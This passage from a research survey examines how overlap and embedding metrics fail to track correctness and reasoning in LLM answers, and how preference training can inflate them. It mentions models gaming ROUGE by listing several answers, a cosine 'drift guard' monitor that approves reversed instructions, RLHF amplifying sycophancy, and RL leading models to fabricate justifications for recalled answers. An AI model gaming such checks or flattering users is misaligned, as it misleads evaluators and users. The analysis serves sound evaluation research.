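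ROUGE-L recall did well even though it is also an overlap metric. At a cutoff of 1, it accepts an answer only if the answer contains every token of the stored one in the same order. Extra words don't lower the score, so long answers aren't penalized. For a question with a one-word answer, this amounts to searching the text for the right word. Santilli and colleagues point out that a model could exploit this by listing several possible answers. The metric is also of little use for grading worked solutions, since a correct derivation almost never contains the whole text of another one.

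AlignScore uses a language model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent. Both it and the LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they could still have the correlation problem. Santilli and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge's errors might depend on vocabulary or writing style, which would be harder to notice than a dependence on length.

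### Embedding similarity and small changes of meaning

The results so far suggest that embedding similarity, which should depend less on exact wording, helps less than one might expect. BERTScore tracked test results only slightly better than BLEU on two of the three sets of programs and slightly worse on the third. It also separated right from wrong factual answers less well than ROUGE did.

Part of the reason is that models like Sentence-BERT average token vectors. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and one token changes while the others keep their vectors. The average moves by at most 2/20, or 0.1. If the original average has a length of 0.7, its cosine with the new one is at least 0.98, however important the changed token was. The 19 unchanged tokens mostly establish what the text is about, so two solutions to the same problem will have similar vectors almost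 regardless of whether both are right.

Swapped relations are even harder to detect from an average of token vectors. "Police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" contain the same words, so their averages would be identical if token vectors didn't depend on context. In real models they do, so a swap or a "not" changes the other tokens' vectors as well, but often not by much. Models also learn these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. A doctor can withhold a drug or administer it, and the rest of the sentence will look the same. Numbers have this problem too, since "2 amperes" and "3 amperes" appear in the same kinds of sentence.

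Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that relies on a cosine cutoff, including a "drift guard" in a system of AI agents. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine is below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that preserved it. The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.83. In one of them, an instruction to withhold a study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the cosine was 0.96.

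A different cutoff would not have helped much. On the two sets of rewrites, the best cutoffs Frias could find, even using the test data itself, gave balanced accuracies of only 0.57 and 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. Changes of quantity were among the worst cases, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.07, meaning that a version with a changed number usually scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did. Negations had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

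Frias attributes this to how people edit text. Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, whereas restating it faithfully in new words replaces most of the original. In Frias's examples, a natural reversal shared about 72 per cent of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement about 6 per cent. A metric that responds mainly to wording will therefore give the reversal a higher score. The two resistor solutions follow the same pattern.

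Frias also tested a grader that, like an overlap metric, judges answers by their similarity to a reference. The grader is part of LlamaIndex, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models. It accepts an answer if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer is at least 0.8. Across nine configurations of embedding models, the grader accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of wrong answers, and it accepted correct answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

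In these tests, wrong versions often closely resembled the original, so Frias also built a balanced set. Each original had variants that kept its meaning and variants that changed it, and both kinds included similar and different wording. With wording held constant, the AUROC for detecting a change of meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across the nine configurations. In direct comparisons between reversals and paraphrases with equally similar wording, the two strongest models reached 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can therefore contain information about negation and other reversals, but the model in the drift guard was near chance on the balanced set.

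Even the better models had no single cutoff that worked for all pairs. The best cutoff typically differed by about 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, and the kind of pair isn't known in advance. Frias tried to correct for shared vocabulary with a formula fitted to the balanced set. The formula's balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one of the older sets of rewrites but only 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate authoring session.

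The audit is small. Its balanced set has ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each of two tasks. One annotator labelled the pairs, and most are short instructions about software or clinical procedures. The exact percentages could easily differ for worked solutions in physics. The failure itself is less surprising, given how these vectors work.

Frias wrote or generated the errors for the audit, so it doesn't show whether models make such mistakes on their own. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, provides some evidence that they do, though Sinha compares answers with the source documents the model was supposed to rely on, not with a reference solution. The main detector combines cosine similarity with two related scores. Sinha set its cutoff to catch about 95 per cent of unsupported answers, then counted how many faithful answers it flagged by mistake.

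When the unsupported answers were answers to other questions, the detector flagged no faithful answers, because the unsupported ones were off topic and similarity alone could identify them. With language models' errors, it wrongly flagged 50 per cent of faithful answers on one benchmark, 88 per cent on another and 100 per cent on HaluEval, a set of errors from ChatGPT. Cosine similarity on its own also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval. A larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better.

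On HaluEval, an LLM judge wrongly flagged only 7 per cent of the faithful answers, but it caught only 67 per cent of the unsupported ones. Sinha estimates that at the same catch rate, an embedding-based detector would still flag about 78 per cent of the faithful answers.

Sinha suggests that preference training makes this problem worse, because it produces fluent errors that stay on topic. The 50 per cent rate came from biographies by GPT-3, which had no such training. Of 30 sampled GPT-3 errors, 73 per cent were invented facts, while 87 per cent of 30 ChatGPT errors were subtle rewordings or plausible but mistaken inferences. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, since the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how their creators collected the errors. But it is consistent with the other evidence that embeddings are good at detecting off-topic answers and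 much less reliable at detecting wrong answers that stay on topic.

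## Do overlap scores track valid reasoning?

A worked solution can differ from the reference solution by using a different method, which is not a fault. It can also contain a step that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps, or reach a wrong final answer. Overlap metrics measure how much the text differs, whatever the reason, so they should track valid reasoning even less well than they track correctness.

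In one problem, a gambler starts with \$50 and bets \$1 at a time on a fair coin, stopping at \$0 or \$200. What is the probability *p* of reaching \$200? One solution treats the gambler's money as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The probability of reaching \$200 from *n* dollars, *y*(*n*), is the average of *y*(*n* − 1) and *y*(*n* + 1), so its graph is a straight line from *y*(0) = 0 to *y*(200) = 1, and *p* = *y*(50) = 50/200 = 0.25. A shorter solution uses the fact that a fair game leaves the gambler with \$50 on average, so 200*p* = 50 and *p* = 0.25. Both solutions are valid, but they share little text.

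Suppose a model copies the first solution but writes that the graph is straight "because the chain has no memory". This step is invalid, since a biased coin also gives a chain without memory, but its graph is curved. A check of the final answer would miss the error because the answer is still 0.25. Overlap with the reference would be high because only a few words have changed.

### Statistics problems marked by people

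Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) used this problem in a University of Leeds study, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* They compiled 2,000 statistics questions with reference solutions and tested five models on 50 held-out questions. The models were a small DeepSeek model, and LLaMA and Mistral models of similar size, both tested before and after fine-tuning on statistics. PhD students marked the answers from 0 to 5 for correctness, step-by-step explanation, and reasoning, which covered conceptual understanding and the justification of the method.

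The researchers averaged the students' marks and compared them with automatic scores. They also used three of the models, DeepSeek and the fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and Mistral, as LLM judges. Each judge received the question, the reference solution and the answer, and applied the same marking criteria as the students.

The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of all answer pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

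| Scorer | Correctness | Explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.086 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.096 |
| BERTScore | 0.047 | −0.006 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek as judge | 0.275 | 0.209 | 0.210 |
| LLaMA as judge | 0.474 | 0.521 | 0.476 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0.450 |

BLEU matched the students' choice of the better-reasoned answer 54 per cent of the time and BERTScore 50 per cent, the same as chance. The best judge matched it 74 per cent of the time. The overlap metrics did no better on the explanation mark, which covers whether the steps were methodologically correct.

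BERTScore looks better when judged by average error, but a low average error doesn't show that a metric can distinguish good reasoning from bad. A metric can have a low average error just by giving nearly every answer a score close to the average mark. Once rescaled to run from 0 to 5, BERTScore's scores differed from the students' reasoning marks by 0.92 on average, not much worse than the DeepSeek judge's 0.79.

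The sample is small, so the correlations for BLEU and Sentence-BERT are hard to distinguish from zero. Even with 250 independent answers, a metric unrelated to the marks would produce a τ beyond ±0.08 about one time in twenty, and these answers aren't fully independent because the five models answered the same 50 questions. The students also sometimes disagreed considerably, especially about explanation and reasoning. The researchers broke ties at random, which pulls τ towards zero, probably more for the judges than for the overlap metrics, since judges award marks in half-point steps.

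BERTScore did better on some models than on others. On the original LLaMA's answers, its correlation with the reasoning mark was 0.236, compared with 0.105 for the DeepSeek judge. Its correlation with correctness was 0.338, slightly above the Mistral judge's 0.319. After LLaMA was fine-tuned, BERTScore's correlation with reasoning fell to 0.017. With only 50 answers per model, all these differences could easily be chance. But if the drop is real, training changed how reliable the metric was, so the scores before and after are hard to compare.

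The reference solutions may also have disadvantaged the overlap metrics. In one published example, about cable sheath thickness, a step in the reference solution reads "Explain why testing these hypotheses is relevant for ensuring product quality". This is an instruction to the person answering, so a good answer need not resemble it.

The judges also had problems. All three were among the models under test, so they may miss the kinds of errors those models make. On the gambler's problem, one model used steps of \$50, wrote down a wrong matrix of probabilities and calculated the chain's stationary distribution, which describes its long-run behaviour and is irrelevant to the question. It answered 0.0519. The DeepSeek judge had the reference solution but still gave 3.5 out of 5 on all three scales. It criticized only the starting distribution, and its correction was also wrong.

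Overlap metrics would probably also have scored this solution generously, since it mentions a Markov chain, states and transitions, as the reference does. The one-line solution mentions none of these. But on a different problem, the judge accepted 3/8 as equal to the reference's 0.375, which an n-gram metric would count as a mismatch.

### The same references, read by a judge

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. Ten medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning for 500 difficult questions. The researchers then compared expert ratings of twelve models' reasoning with automatic scores. Correlations with the expert ratings ranged from −0.17 to 0.45 for BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings.

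An LLM judge's correlation was 0.68 to 0.87 when it saw the experts' reasoning, but only 0.01 to 0.27 when it didn't. The reference solutions therefore contained a lot of useful information. The overlap metrics had access to the same text, so they failed because of how they compared the answers with it.

Comparing average scores for whole models didn't fix the problem. Med42-70B had the highest BERTScore of the twelve models but the lowest average rating from the experts. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B had the lowest BERTScore, but the judge with the reference ranked it second. BLEURT did better at the top of the ranking, where MedGemma-27B had both the highest BLEURT score and the highest expert rating.

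These ratings may even have favoured overlap metrics. In one example, a patient develops pneumonia a week after being admitted to hospital with a stroke. The model's answer correctly identifies a bacterial infection acquired in hospital but gives the wrong bacterium. It gets 2 out of 3 for reasoning, apparently because it contains two of the three steps in the expert's solution. If the experts rated all the answers this way, they were partly measuring whether a model's steps matched those in the reference.

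Researchers still use overlap metrics partly because they are fast. Scoring a model's answers took an average of 9 minutes with all the text-similarity metrics combined, about 5 hours with the judge and 62 hours with human experts. *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which models put the stages of a clinical procedure in order and explain their choice. The explanation's BERTScore against an expert-checked reference makes up 20 per cent of the official score. The organizers chose BERTScore because good explanations can differ in wording. Its influence may be small in practice, since a difference of 0.03 in BERTScore changes the total by only 0.6 points out of 100.

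### Results by type of error

An overall correlation doesn't show which errors a metric misses. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by dividing reasoning errors into nine types. Four are missing steps, repetition, redundant information and hallucinations, meaning irrelevant or wrong information that isn't in the problem. The other five are contradictions of the problem, steps that contradict each other, missing common knowledge, arithmetic errors and bad grammar.

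The researchers first tested metrics on artificial errors. They took reference solutions from six datasets and altered half of them, for example by removing or negating a step, swapping two steps, or inserting a step from another problem. In mathematics they also changed numbers and operations. Overlap metrics often separated altered solutions from unaltered ones perfectly. But the unaltered solutions were identical to the references and got the highest possible score, so a metric could detect any alteration that lowered the score at all. Real solutions almost never match the reference exactly, so these results don't show that the metrics would find errors in them.

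On all three mathematics datasets, ROUGE-L couldn't detect changed operations at all, probably because common ROUGE software removes symbols before comparing texts, so "6 + 2" and "6 - 2" become identical. The version of ROUGE that counts single words also couldn't detect steps in the wrong order, because it ignores order.

Golovneva and colleagues then had five experts mark errors in model-written solutions. Two of the datasets, GSM8K and ESNLI, have reference solutions. The experts marked 200 solutions from GSM8K, which contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and 151 from ESNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives AUROCs, the probability that a solution without the error scores higher than one with it. The paper instead reports Somers' D, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when an error is either present or absent.

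| Error | ROUGE-L, GSM8K | BERTScore, GSM8K | ROUGE-L, ESNLI | BERTScore, ESNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Redundant information | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Contradiction of the problem | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Faulty logic | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

On GSM8K, both metrics did fairly well on all four errors. This is some of the best evidence that overlap can track reasoning, but the conditions were favourable. The problems are simple, and there are usually few natural ways to solve them. The published examples also show that the model wrote in the dataset's own format, which repeats each calculation inside special brackets. Because style varied so little, differences in wording were more likely to reflect differences in content.

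Mistakes in arithmetic problems also tend to spread. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two sandwiches at \$7.50, two bags of chips at \$1.50 and two cookies at \$1.00, with a 20 per cent delivery fee and a \$5 tip. The model counts only one of each, so it gets \$10 for the food instead of \$20, \$2 for delivery instead of \$4, and a total of \$17 instead of \$29. This one error changes nearly every later number, so overlap with a correct solution falls by much more than it would for a single wrong token.

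On ESNLI, both metrics still detected missing steps but did poorly on the other errors. Under ROUGE-L, solutions with faulty logic outscored those without it about two-thirds of the time. Only 17 solutions had this error, so the figure is uncertain, though it differs significantly from chance. Apart from those for missing steps, the table's other ESNLI results, including BERTScore's for faulty logic, don't differ significantly from chance.

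One of ROSCOE's own scores uses embeddings better by comparing solutions step by step. It matches each reference step to the most similar step in the answer, and the score is the similarity of the worst match. With a standard embedding model, this raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.91 for missing steps and 0.83 for faulty logic. On ESNLI it reached 0.81 for missing steps, but its 0.43 for faulty logic was again no better than chance. Comparing steps separately therefore helps find missing steps but doesn't reliably detect invalid inferences.

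### Written proofs

Proofs are a stricter test because the statement to be proved is already known, so there are only steps to check and no final answer. In *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, using theorems and human-written proofs from the website ProofWiki. University mathematics students marked each step for errors and rated each whole proof from 0 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. The researchers also compared the generated proofs with the human-written ones using GLEU, an n-gram metric related to BLEU.

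GLEU has a reported correlation of 0.93 with the correctness of full proofs. If this holds for individual proofs, it is strong evidence that overlap tracks valid reasoning. But the figure more plausibly compares average scores for a few systems, as CodeBLEU's high correlations do.

Comparing two of the systems shows how overlap can mislead. One searched for relevant theorems and definitions and received the titles of the 20 best matches. The other received the titles that the human-written proof cites.

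| Measure | Titles found by search | Titles from the human proof |
|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 26.58 | 35.27 |
| Correct proofs | 24% | 24% |
| Correct steps | 33.56% | 26.30% |

GLEU rose by about a third, but the share of correct proofs stayed the same and the share of correct steps fell. This is probably because the model could infer from the titles which route the human author had taken, then use the same terms and cite the same results without being any better at connecting them. The fall in correct steps may be partly due to chance, since the students marked proofs of only 100 theorems, but their marks show no improvement to match the rise in GLEU.

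The reference can also be wrong. One theorem in the study states that an even integer plus 5 is odd, and the human proof on ProofWiki contains an error. The model's proof is correct but differs substantially from the human one, so an overlap metric would penalize it.

These models were weak and could prove some theorems that need two to six steps. More recent work on grading proofs uses other methods. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that strong language models, a marking scheme for each problem and combined verdicts all matter for reliable grading. A marking scheme can state what a proof must establish without prescribing its wording.

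### Which reasoning errors overlap can detect

The pattern across these studies largely follows from how much text an error changes. For a reference solution with five steps of 12 tokens each, an answer that leaves out one step but otherwise copies the reference has a ROUGE-L score of 0.89. An answer that copies all five steps and adds an off-topic one of the same length, with no matching words, scores 0.91. But an answer that only changes "odd" to "even" in the decisive inference scores 0.98.

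Overlap scores can therefore detect missing and off-topic steps, at least when the answer otherwise follows the reference's approach and style. They don't distinguish necessary steps from optional ones, so a valid solution that leaves out an obvious line of algebra loses as much as one with a gap in its argument. An early calculation mistake can also lower the score if it changes many later numbers, as in Rory's order.

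Reference overlap is much worse at detecting invalid inferences that reuse the problem's wording. In an ESNLI example, the premise describes people standing in a line for beer and curry, and the question is whether people are standing in line. The model answers no, on the grounds that they are standing in line for beer and curry, "not just standing in line". The inference is invalid, but almost every word comes from the problem, and a correct explanation would use most of the same words.

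*MedMeta* (2026) shows a similar problem with longer texts. Six models wrote conclusions for medical meta-analyses (which combine the results of earlier studies), once from the real evidence and once from negated evidence. Average BERTScores were 0.835 to 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. Four of the six models scored slightly higher with the negated evidence, though the differences were within the margin of error. The models may have reasoned validly from false premises, so this isn't a direct test of their inferences. But if BERTScore barely changes when a conclusion is false, it is unlikely to reveal one false inference in the middle of a long solution.

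A rise in overlap after training is therefore poor evidence that a model makes fewer false inferences, because it could also mean that the model leaves out fewer steps or stays closer to the subject.

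## How can preference training raise overlap without raising correctness?

Preference training changes how often a model writes each kind of answer. If high-reward answers tend to resemble the reference solutions, average overlap goes up, whatever the reason for the resemblance. A short calculation makes this exact and shows how correctness changes.

### The covariance result

DPO relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, that solution is

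$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

At λ = 0 this is the starting model, and a larger λ means a weaker KL penalty and more pressure towards high rewards. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. For any model *q*, the objective can be rewritten as

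$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[q \Vert \pi_0] = \beta \log Z_\lambda - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[q \Vert \pi_\lambda]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *q*. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals $\pi_\lambda$, so no other model does as well.

Now let *M* be any number that one can compute from an answer, such as its ROUGE-L score. When λ increases slightly, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at the rate $r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The average of *M* therefore changes at the rate

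$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[M] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[M r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[M]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(M, r)$$

The covariance is computed over the model's own answers to one question at the current λ. It is positive if answers with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average overlap. The change in overlap on a test set is the average change over its questions. The same formula holds for correctness, with *C* (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) in place of *M*. A rise in overlap therefore shows that reward covaried positively with overlap at some λ, but not that it did so with correctness.

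Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version for the whole change rather than the rate. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[M] - \mathbb{E}_0[M] = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda}\,\text{Cov}_0\big(M, e^{\lambda r}\big)$$

This needs only the starting model's answers and their rewards. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any bounded quantity. A similar theorem covers best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and a reward model picks one.

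### Two coin flips

Suppose that a model's answers to some question vary in only two ways. Half are in the style of the reference solution (*S* = 1) and half aren't (*S* = 0). Half are correct and half are wrong, independently of style. Let the overlap score be

$$M = 0.20 + 0.40\,S + 0.05\,C$$

Style counts for eight times as much as correctness in this example. The numbers are invented, but the earlier resistor example had a far larger imbalance. Average overlap starts at 0.425.

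With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for style alone, the share of answers in the reference style becomes $e/(1+e)$, or 73.1 per cent. Overlap rises by 0.40 × 0.231 = 0.092, while half of the answers are still correct. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer, correctness rises by 23 percentage points, but overlap rises by only 0.05 × 0.231 = 0.012. Judged by overlap, the first model would appear to have improved eight times as much as the second.

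Mixed rewards can send the two measures in opposite directions:

| Reward | Change in correctness (points) | Change in overlap |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | 0 | +0.092 |
| *C* | +23 | +0.012 |
| *S* − ½*C* | −12 | +0.086 |
| *C* − *S* | +23 | −0.081 |

Labellers could unintentionally produce something like the third reward, which penalises correct answers, if they judged by appearance and the wrong answers were, on average, a little more fluent or confident.

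Rewarding style can also raise correctness if answers in the reference style are more likely to be correct. Suppose that 60 per cent of the answers in the reference style are correct, against 40 per cent of the others. Rewarding style alone then raises correctness by 4.6 points and overlap by 0.095. Overlap rises by almost the same amount when style and correctness are independent, so a researcher can tell almost nothing from the overlap score about which case applies.

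Even a weak preference for the reference style can raise overlap without raising correctness. If labellers choose that style 55 per cent of the time when everything else is equal, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of 0.20. This advantage raises the share of answers in that style from 50 per cent to 55 per cent at β = 1, and to 88 per cent at β = 0.1, where overlap rises by 0.15.

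The effect also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that for a trait an answer either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. If only 1 per cent of the answers were in the reference style, the first reward in the table would raise that share to just 2.7 per cent. Reweighting has the largest effect on a model whose style still varies. SFT on a few solutions from the dataset could plausibly produce such a model.

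### How well the result describes real training

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-*N* sampling, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those prompts as *N* grew, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from. The direction of the change could therefore be predicted from the rewards, at least for best-of-*N*, but this experiment does not show that overlap scores behave the same way.

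The size of the change is harder to predict. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but real training stops before that. The covariance can also change sign during training. The weights $e^{\lambda r}$ grow so quickly that a few answers with extreme rewards can outweigh a large majority once λ is high, so overlap might rise early and fall later. Methods that drop the KL penalty optimize a different objective, but they also make highly rewarded answers more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for the broader question of which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

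A researcher can estimate the effect of idealised preference training without training a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) samples 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweights them exponentially by reward, to check whether its findings on best-of-*N* also hold for an idealised KL-penalised model. The same weights could be used to forecast both overlap and correctness. Under strong optimisation pressure, the forecast would depend on a handful of answers, and it could never include an answer that the starting model didn't write.

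The formula also treats every question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on some questions can change its answers to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. Questions with only wrong answers contribute nothing to learning, yet the trained models gave fewer different final answers to these questions than the starting models did over the same number of attempts.

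Song and colleagues counted final answers, so their result doesn't directly concern wording. But if a narrowing of answers can spread from solved problems to unsolved ones, a habit of phrasing presumably can too. Overlap could then rise on problems that the model gets wrong just as often as before.

### Reference solutions as the preferred answers

The most direct way to make reward and overlap rise and fall together is to build the preference pairs from the reference solutions. For a dataset of worked problems, the dataset's own solution can be marked as preferred and a model's attempt as rejected. No one has to label anything, and the preferred answer is nearly always correct.

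Suppose the model's attempts are correct 60 per cent of the time. Correctness then distinguishes the two answers in only 40 per cent of the pairs, because in the rest both are right, while style distinguishes them in every pair if the dataset's solutions have a recognisable style that the model doesn't yet share. A reward model trained on these pairs can reach a low loss by recognising that style without checking any steps, and DPO can lower its loss in the same way. If the test problems come from the same dataset, their reference solutions have the same style, so overlap should go up.

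This argument is an inference from the training loss, and we can't tell from it how much a particular reward model relies on style. A capable one might also learn to spot errors in the 40 per cent of pairs that contain them. One could weaken the incentive to rely on style by having the same model write both answers in each pair and sorting them by correctness, since the preferred and rejected answers would then differ much less in style.

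If a large language model wrote both the reference solutions and the preferred answers, they will share its habits, even if none of the preferred answers is itself a reference. Honest labellers' preferences can also raise overlap without raising correctness. Shapira and colleagues show that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a trait earns a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of preferring the answer with the trait are positive on average, over pairs where only one answer has it.

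A style can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of being preferred. Suppose labellers favour the reference style with a probability of 60 per cent in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent in the tenth, perhaps because there it leaves out something essential. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so under weak pressure the style becomes less common even though labellers usually prefer it.

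### Length and stopping

All the n-gram metrics depend on length. If a reference solution has 60 tokens and an answer has 120, their longest common subsequence might be 30 tokens. With recall and precision weighted equally, ROUGE-L is twice the length of that subsequence divided by the total length of both texts, so the score is 60/180, or 0.33. If the second half of the answer is only chatter after the result, and training teaches the model to stop there, ROUGE-L rises to 60/120, or 0.50, even though the mathematics is the same.

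Longer answers can raise overlap too. If an answer is half as long as its reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If the answer grows to the reference's length and keeps the same n-gram precisions, its score nearly triples. METEOR emphasises recall, so an answer that covers more of the reference can also score higher even if it adds some extra words.

Preference labels can change the length of a trained model's answers even when the answers being labelled stay the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling answers for DPO. One prefers the larger model's answer, and the other uses GPT-4o's judgements. On general chat prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The paper attributes this to LLM judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. The length difference was measured,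 but the effect of such a difference on overlap for worked solutions is inferred. Overlap could rise or fall, depending on whether the model's answers start out shorter or longer than the references.

Reinforcement learning can cause much larger changes. *Creative Priming* (2026) measured the style of answers on NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, after several kinds of training. Average length ranged from 23 to 410 tokens across the methods compared. Of two reinforcement learning methods, DGRPO shortened answers and sentences and removed nearly all formatting, while DARLING lengthened answers and doubled the use of lists. The range would probably be narrower on physics or mathematics problems, because NoveltyBench uses creative prompts and the methods aim at variety.

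Preference training may also shorten answers by removing steps that helped. Zhao and colleagues expect labellers to mark down answers that go back to check a step, unless their instructions tell them not to. Textbook reference solutions rarely contain false starts or second attempts. Suppose an answer of 80 tokens shares 45 with a reference of 60, and 20 of its other tokens are a check that found no mistake. Its ROUGE-L is 0.64, and without the check it would be 0.75. A model that stopped checking would gain overlap on every problem and lose correctness on those where the check would have caught a mistake. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off, but it is one plausible way to get the third row of the coin-flip table.

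### Layout and templates

Many datasets of worked problems use fixed phrases to list the given quantities, introduce the solution and announce the answer. In the example above, suppose the shortened answer has 60 tokens and shares 30 with the reference. If the model learns to replace 12 tokens that matched nothing with a 12-token template that the reference also uses, ROUGE-L rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Together with the earlier change in length, this more than doubles the score from 0.33, although the model still makes the same calculations.

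Formatting marks, such as asterisks for bold type, affect scores less in common ROUGE software, which removes symbols, than in versions of BLEU that count them as tokens. Fixed phrases affect both ROUGE and BLEU scores.

Published measurements show that models have a recognisable style, but they show less clearly what preference training contributes to it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) tracked 24 features of style in 13 models and found that between 15 and 23 features diverged by more than 10 per cent, depending on the model, with an average of 19.9. Instruction-tuned and commercial models diverged no less than the others. Post-training therefore doesn't remove the divergence, and it can't be the only cause, because models without post-training also diverge.

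*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, of one model before and after post-training. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on ten topics. The base version used 28 formatting features in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used 5 in 9,241 words. The paper attributes this to RLHF, but the tuned version had also gone through SFT, so we can't tell which stage was responsible. Ten essays from one model family are a small sample, but they are enough to show that post-training doesn't always add formatting.

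Changes in style also affect word choice, not just layout. *Creative Priming* compares how often models use function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry little information about the topic and which scholars have long used to work out who wrote disputed texts. DARLING caused the largest shift in function words, and the paper concludes that much of its effect was on style rather than content. N-gram metrics count function words like any others, so a model whose use of them moves closer to the reference's gains overlap on every problem.

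Such a shift can raise or lower overlap, depending on who wrote the references. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares human texts with continuations of the same openings, at similar lengths, by base models and their post-trained versions. It concludes that post-training moves a model's writing away from human text. This should lower overlap with reference solutions written by people and raise it with those written by a chat model, which are increasingly common. The same trained model could therefore appear to improve on one benchmark and get worse on another, even if training didn't change how well it solves the problems.

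### Memorised solutions

Overlap can also rise because a model recalls text from its training data. If a test problem was in that data, recalling its solution raises both overlap and correctness, but the model may be no better at solving new problems. If the test problem is only a near-duplicate of a training problem, recall can produce a wrong answer with high overlap. Suppose the 4-ohm resistor in the earlier example becomes a 10-ohm one, so the current is 1 ampere. The old solution, recalled word for word, differs from the new reference in four of its 20 tokens, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.80 even though it is wrong from the first calculation onwards.

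Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, studied what reinforcement learning does when a model has already been trained on the answers to its training problems. They chose about 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 medical questions that the model usually got wrong. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on the final answers, with full reasoning for only a fifth of the problems, and then used reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding correct answers.

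Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 49.5 per cent after SFT to 61.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. But when an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared correct answers to the medical training questions, it rated the reasoning after reinforcement learning worse than the reasoning after SFT. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model was retrieving the answer and then writing a justification for it.

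They looked for signs of this inside the model with the logit lens, a technique that translates the state of an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word. After reinforcement learning, the final answer had a high probability in unusually early layers throughout the solution. They also compared how well the model predicts a text that gives the reasoning first with how well it predicts one that gives the answer first. If the model predicts the reasoning-first text much better, that suggests the answer depends on the reasoning.

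| Model | Gap on training problems | Gap on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.84 | 13.72 |
| After SFT | 6.08 | 6.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 4.28 |

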